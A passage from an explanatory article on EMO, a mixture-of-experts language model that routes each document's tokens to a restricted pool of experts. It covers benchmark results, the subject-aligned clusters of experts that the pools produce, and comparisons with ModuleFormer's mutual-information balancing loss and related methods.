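EMO's GSM8K score is about 14% lower than the standard model's. In shorter runs of 130 billion tokens, EMO also trailed on the generative tasks (49.2 compared with 51.0) and GSM8K (4.2 compared with 5.2), so chance is a less likely explanation. Restricting documents to pools appears to make the model somewhat worse at writing answers but leave its knowledge largely intact.

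Pools can also reorganize a model late in training. The researchers trained a standard MoE on 1 trillion tokens and introduced pools only for the last 50 billion. Restricting this model to a quarter of its experts lowered its MMLU score from 42.3% to 38.8%. That 3.5-point drop is larger than EMO's 1.4 but much smaller than the drop for the standard model trained without pools.

### Subjects instead of parts of speech

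To see what the experts had learned, the researchers grouped tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their router weights. EMO's clusters matched subjects, such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and books, while the standard model's matched types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

The researchers also compared average expert usage across 24 categories of web page. In the standard model, most pairs of categories had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical patterns of use. In EMO, similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and the model used more similar experts for related categories than for unrelated ones.

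Pools force tokens within a document to use similar experts, so that part of the result is unsurprising. The match between clusters and subjects is more informative, because the method does not directly require different documents on the same subject to share a pool. The standard model apparently also balanced load over many documents, so doing that alone was not enough to produce clusters by subject.

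Still, the clusters describe patterns across all the experts, not what any one expert does. EMO also doesn't necessarily have more concept-aligned experts than the standard model, because prepositions and health are both recognizable concepts that an expert can handle. A pool for medical articles has to process their prepositions, dates and prices too, so EMO may align its experts more closely with broad subjects but less closely with smaller concepts.

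### Rewarding spread and predictable routing

*EMO* names ModuleFormer as its closest predecessor. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, also wanted groups of experts that could work without the rest of the model, but they relied on a loss instead of a restriction. The loss is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another:

L_MI = −H(average router weights) + average of H(router weights for each token)

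Lowering the first term spreads usage over all experts, and lowering the second makes the choice of experts for each token more predictable. Monet's uniformity and ambiguity losses have the same two goals, as do LIMoE's global and local losses.

The loss still favors equal shares. If a router puts all of each token's weight on one expert, and each of the four concepts (70%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the tokens) has its own expert, the mutual information between tokens and experts is 0.86 nats. It rises to 1.39 nats if the router divides the tokens equally among the four experts, no matter how this mixes the concepts.

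The earlier model *Mod-Squad* (2022) instead used the mutual information between experts and labeled tasks, which reverses the preference. If the four concepts were tasks, one expert per task would score 0.86, while the equal arrangement that doesn't split the three rarer ones would score 0.51, because two of its experts mix tasks. Splitting a common task over several experts doesn't lower the score, as long as they don't handle other tasks. The objective therefore fits skewed frequencies well, but it requires knowing each token's concept.

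Shen and colleagues compared balancing methods in models trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 17.47 with the mutual-information loss, 18.20 with an established balancing loss and 19.36 with no balancing. Scores on other tests were about the same for the two balancing losses. The mutual-information loss also made expert usage differ more between domains.

To create smaller models, researchers fine-tuned ModuleFormer on Python code with a loss that concentrates usage on fewer experts, the opposite of load balancing. About half of the experts were then used less than 0.3% as often as the most-used ones. Removing 40% to 50% of the parameters didn't reduce performance on programming problems.

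EMO reports an attempted reproduction of ModuleFormer that did no better than a standard MoE. The reproduction's performance fell sharply when fewer than 40% of the experts were kept, whereas EMO's own model still worked well with 12.5%. This is probably because ModuleFormer's loss treats every token separately. A router that sends all prepositions to one expert and all dates to another can score perfectly on this loss, but a medical article will then use both experts, along with most of the others. EMO's pools instead reward a router for sending one article's tokens to the same group of experts.
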